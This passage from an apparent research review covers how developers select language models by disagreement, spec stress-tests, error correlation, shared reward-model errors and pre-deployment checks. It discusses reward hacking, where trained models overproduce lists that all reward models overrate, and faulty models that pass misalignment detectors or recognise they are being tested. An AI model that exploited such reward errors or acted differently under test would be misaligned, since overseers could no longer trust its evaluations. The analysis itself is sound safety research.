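Liu's method chooses an answer to one problem, but a developer could adapt it to choose a model by counting how often each candidate matches the consensus of a panel of outside models. Unlike a score based on disagreement among the candidates, this count could reveal a mistake they all share. But it would also penalize a candidate for being right where the panel is wrong. Liu notes that when a panel's members differ greatly in ability, their vote does not beat the strongest member. The adaptation is therefore least suitable when the candidates are better than any available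 panel, and it still needs testing as a way to rank models.

### Disagreement as a test of the specification

Models sometimes disagree because nobody has clearly said what they should do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement to find such cases. They paired values such as following instructions and moral responsibility, and had language models write more than 410,000 requests in which the paired values conflict. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores.

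Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. On a random sample of requests, all five models broke the specification, or came close enough to be ambiguous, 1.1% of the time. The rate was 5.1% on requests where the five disagreed strongly. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other and passages that allow several readings. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the specification gave no reason to prefer one.

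An outlier is therefore not necessarily the faulty candidate, since the specification may allow its behaviour or may require two incompatible things. Disagreement among judges also limits how far a developer can choose models by written requirements. Any two of the three judges agreed on only about 70% of verdicts, so the same candidate could pass or fail depending on the judge. A verifier checking Turtlebot's collision requirements avoids this problem because the requirements are formulas, which have only one reading.

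Developers could also use Zhang and colleagues' search for conflicting requests to find inputs for comparing their own candidate models. Like a gradient attack, the search can find large disagreements but cannot show that no larger ones exist. The natural next experiment is to fine-tune a pool of models from several pretraining runs, rank them by disagreement on such requests, and then run audits like those at Anthropic. None of the large-model studies above ran that whole sequence.

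### Errors that large models share

The *Anna Karenina* hypothesis requires faulty models to fail in different ways, and large models often do not. Liu measured how strongly errors on the same problems were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that two solvers always err together. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Using models from different families instead of repeated answers from one model therefore reduced the correlation by less than a third.

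Liu also gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. Let $a$ be the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation of their errors, $M$ the number of models and $s$ the chance that a model which errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. With $k=1/\rho-1$, the rate is

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}.$$

The product is the probability that every model errs, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the same wrong answer. If four models are each right 70% of the time, all four are wrong on 0.8% of problems when their errors are independent and on 11.4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.47. With that correlation and $s$ equal to one half, they all give the same wrong answer on 0.7% of problems, about 14 times as many as under independence.

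How often all four models gave the same wrong answer depended heavily on the subject. They did so on 0.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, 3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and offers up to ten options per question. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. In the science questions that Liu inspected, the models had all applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it did not fit.

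Models may also be growing more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a similarity measure called CAPA and concludes that more capable models are more similar. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that excess agreement rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026. This comparison cannot separate the effect of being newer from that of being more powerful. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so part of the convergence may be towards better answers. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models pretrained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. If that continues at larger sizes, repeating pretraining would add less variety to a pool than the one-billion-parameter results suggest.

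Shared errors matter more when a model is trained against the pool. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to earn high scores from five reward models together. About 8% of the responses in the preference data for an assistant were lists, but lists made up roughly 50% of the trained model's responses, because the reward models all overrated them. Summaries doubled in length for a similar reason. Training had shifted the model toward responses that were rare in the reward models' data, where the reward models all erred in the same direction.

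*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why this effect can be so large. The best possible training against a reward $r$, with a penalty $\lambda$ for moving away from the original model, multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If $\lambda=0.5$ and the reward overrates a response by 1, that response's probability relative to the others ends up $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as high as it should be. Averaging many reward models removes random errors, but if all of them overrate the response by 1, so does their average, and the factor stays at 7.4 however many models the developer adds.

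### What selection does to hidden faults

Choosing a model by any check changes which faults are likely to survive. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a simple case. Suppose that 10% of training runs give a sound model, one that behaves well outside the test too, and that 90% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones pass a check. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are sound and 900 are faulty, and 90 of each pass. By Bayes' rule,

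$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\cdot 0.9}{0.1\cdot 0.9+0.9\cdot 0.1}=50\%.$$

Discarding the runs that fail therefore raises the share of sound models from 10% to 50%, leaving 90 sound models and 90 faulty ones. The remaining faulty models all have faults that the check missed, so running the same check again would not help. A second check of equal quality that misses different faults would leave 81 sound models and 9 faulty ones, or 90% sound. If it misses the same faults as the first, it would leave 81 sound models and all 90 faulty ones, and the share would fall slightly to 47%. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, which could cause many checks to miss the same faults.

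Training against the check is different because, if a small change to the weights is enough to make a faulty model pass, training will probably find that change and leave the underlying fault in place. The post estimates that only about 10% of models trained this way would be sound, the same as with no check. The 10% is an intuition about training, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment fits the intuition, since training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score without improving the audit results.

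Discarding runs also helps less when the check is weak. If only 1% of runs produce a sound model and a sound model is twice as likely to pass as a faulty one, about 2% of the models that pass are sound.

A commenter on the post objects that training runs are not independent, because a method may work every time or fail every time. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all runs are sound and a 90% chance that all are faulty. A developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually get one in either case, so the chance that it is sound stays at 10%. The number of models that failed before it then becomes important evidence.

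| First run to pass | Chance it is sound, independent runs | Chance it is sound, all runs alike |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model probably fall somewhere between these columns, and their shared weak points suggest they are far from independent. A developer should therefore record how many candidates failed before one passed, and treat a long series of failures as a reason to change the training instead of trying another seed.

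When runs are independent, the size of the pool limits how much harm selection can do. If 1% of runs produce a faulty model that scores especially well on the check, a pool of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing one. Selection therefore picks such a model at most about 15% of the time, even if it always ranks first. Training against the check has no such limit, because it can create models that would never have appeared in the pool.

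In practice, selecting and training are less distinct, because developers use test results to decide what to train next. After many rounds, their methods may fit the check as well. Another Alignment Forum post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of good behaviour, so the useful question is which to train on and which to hold back. How well developers can still judge the result depends on which measures they hold back.
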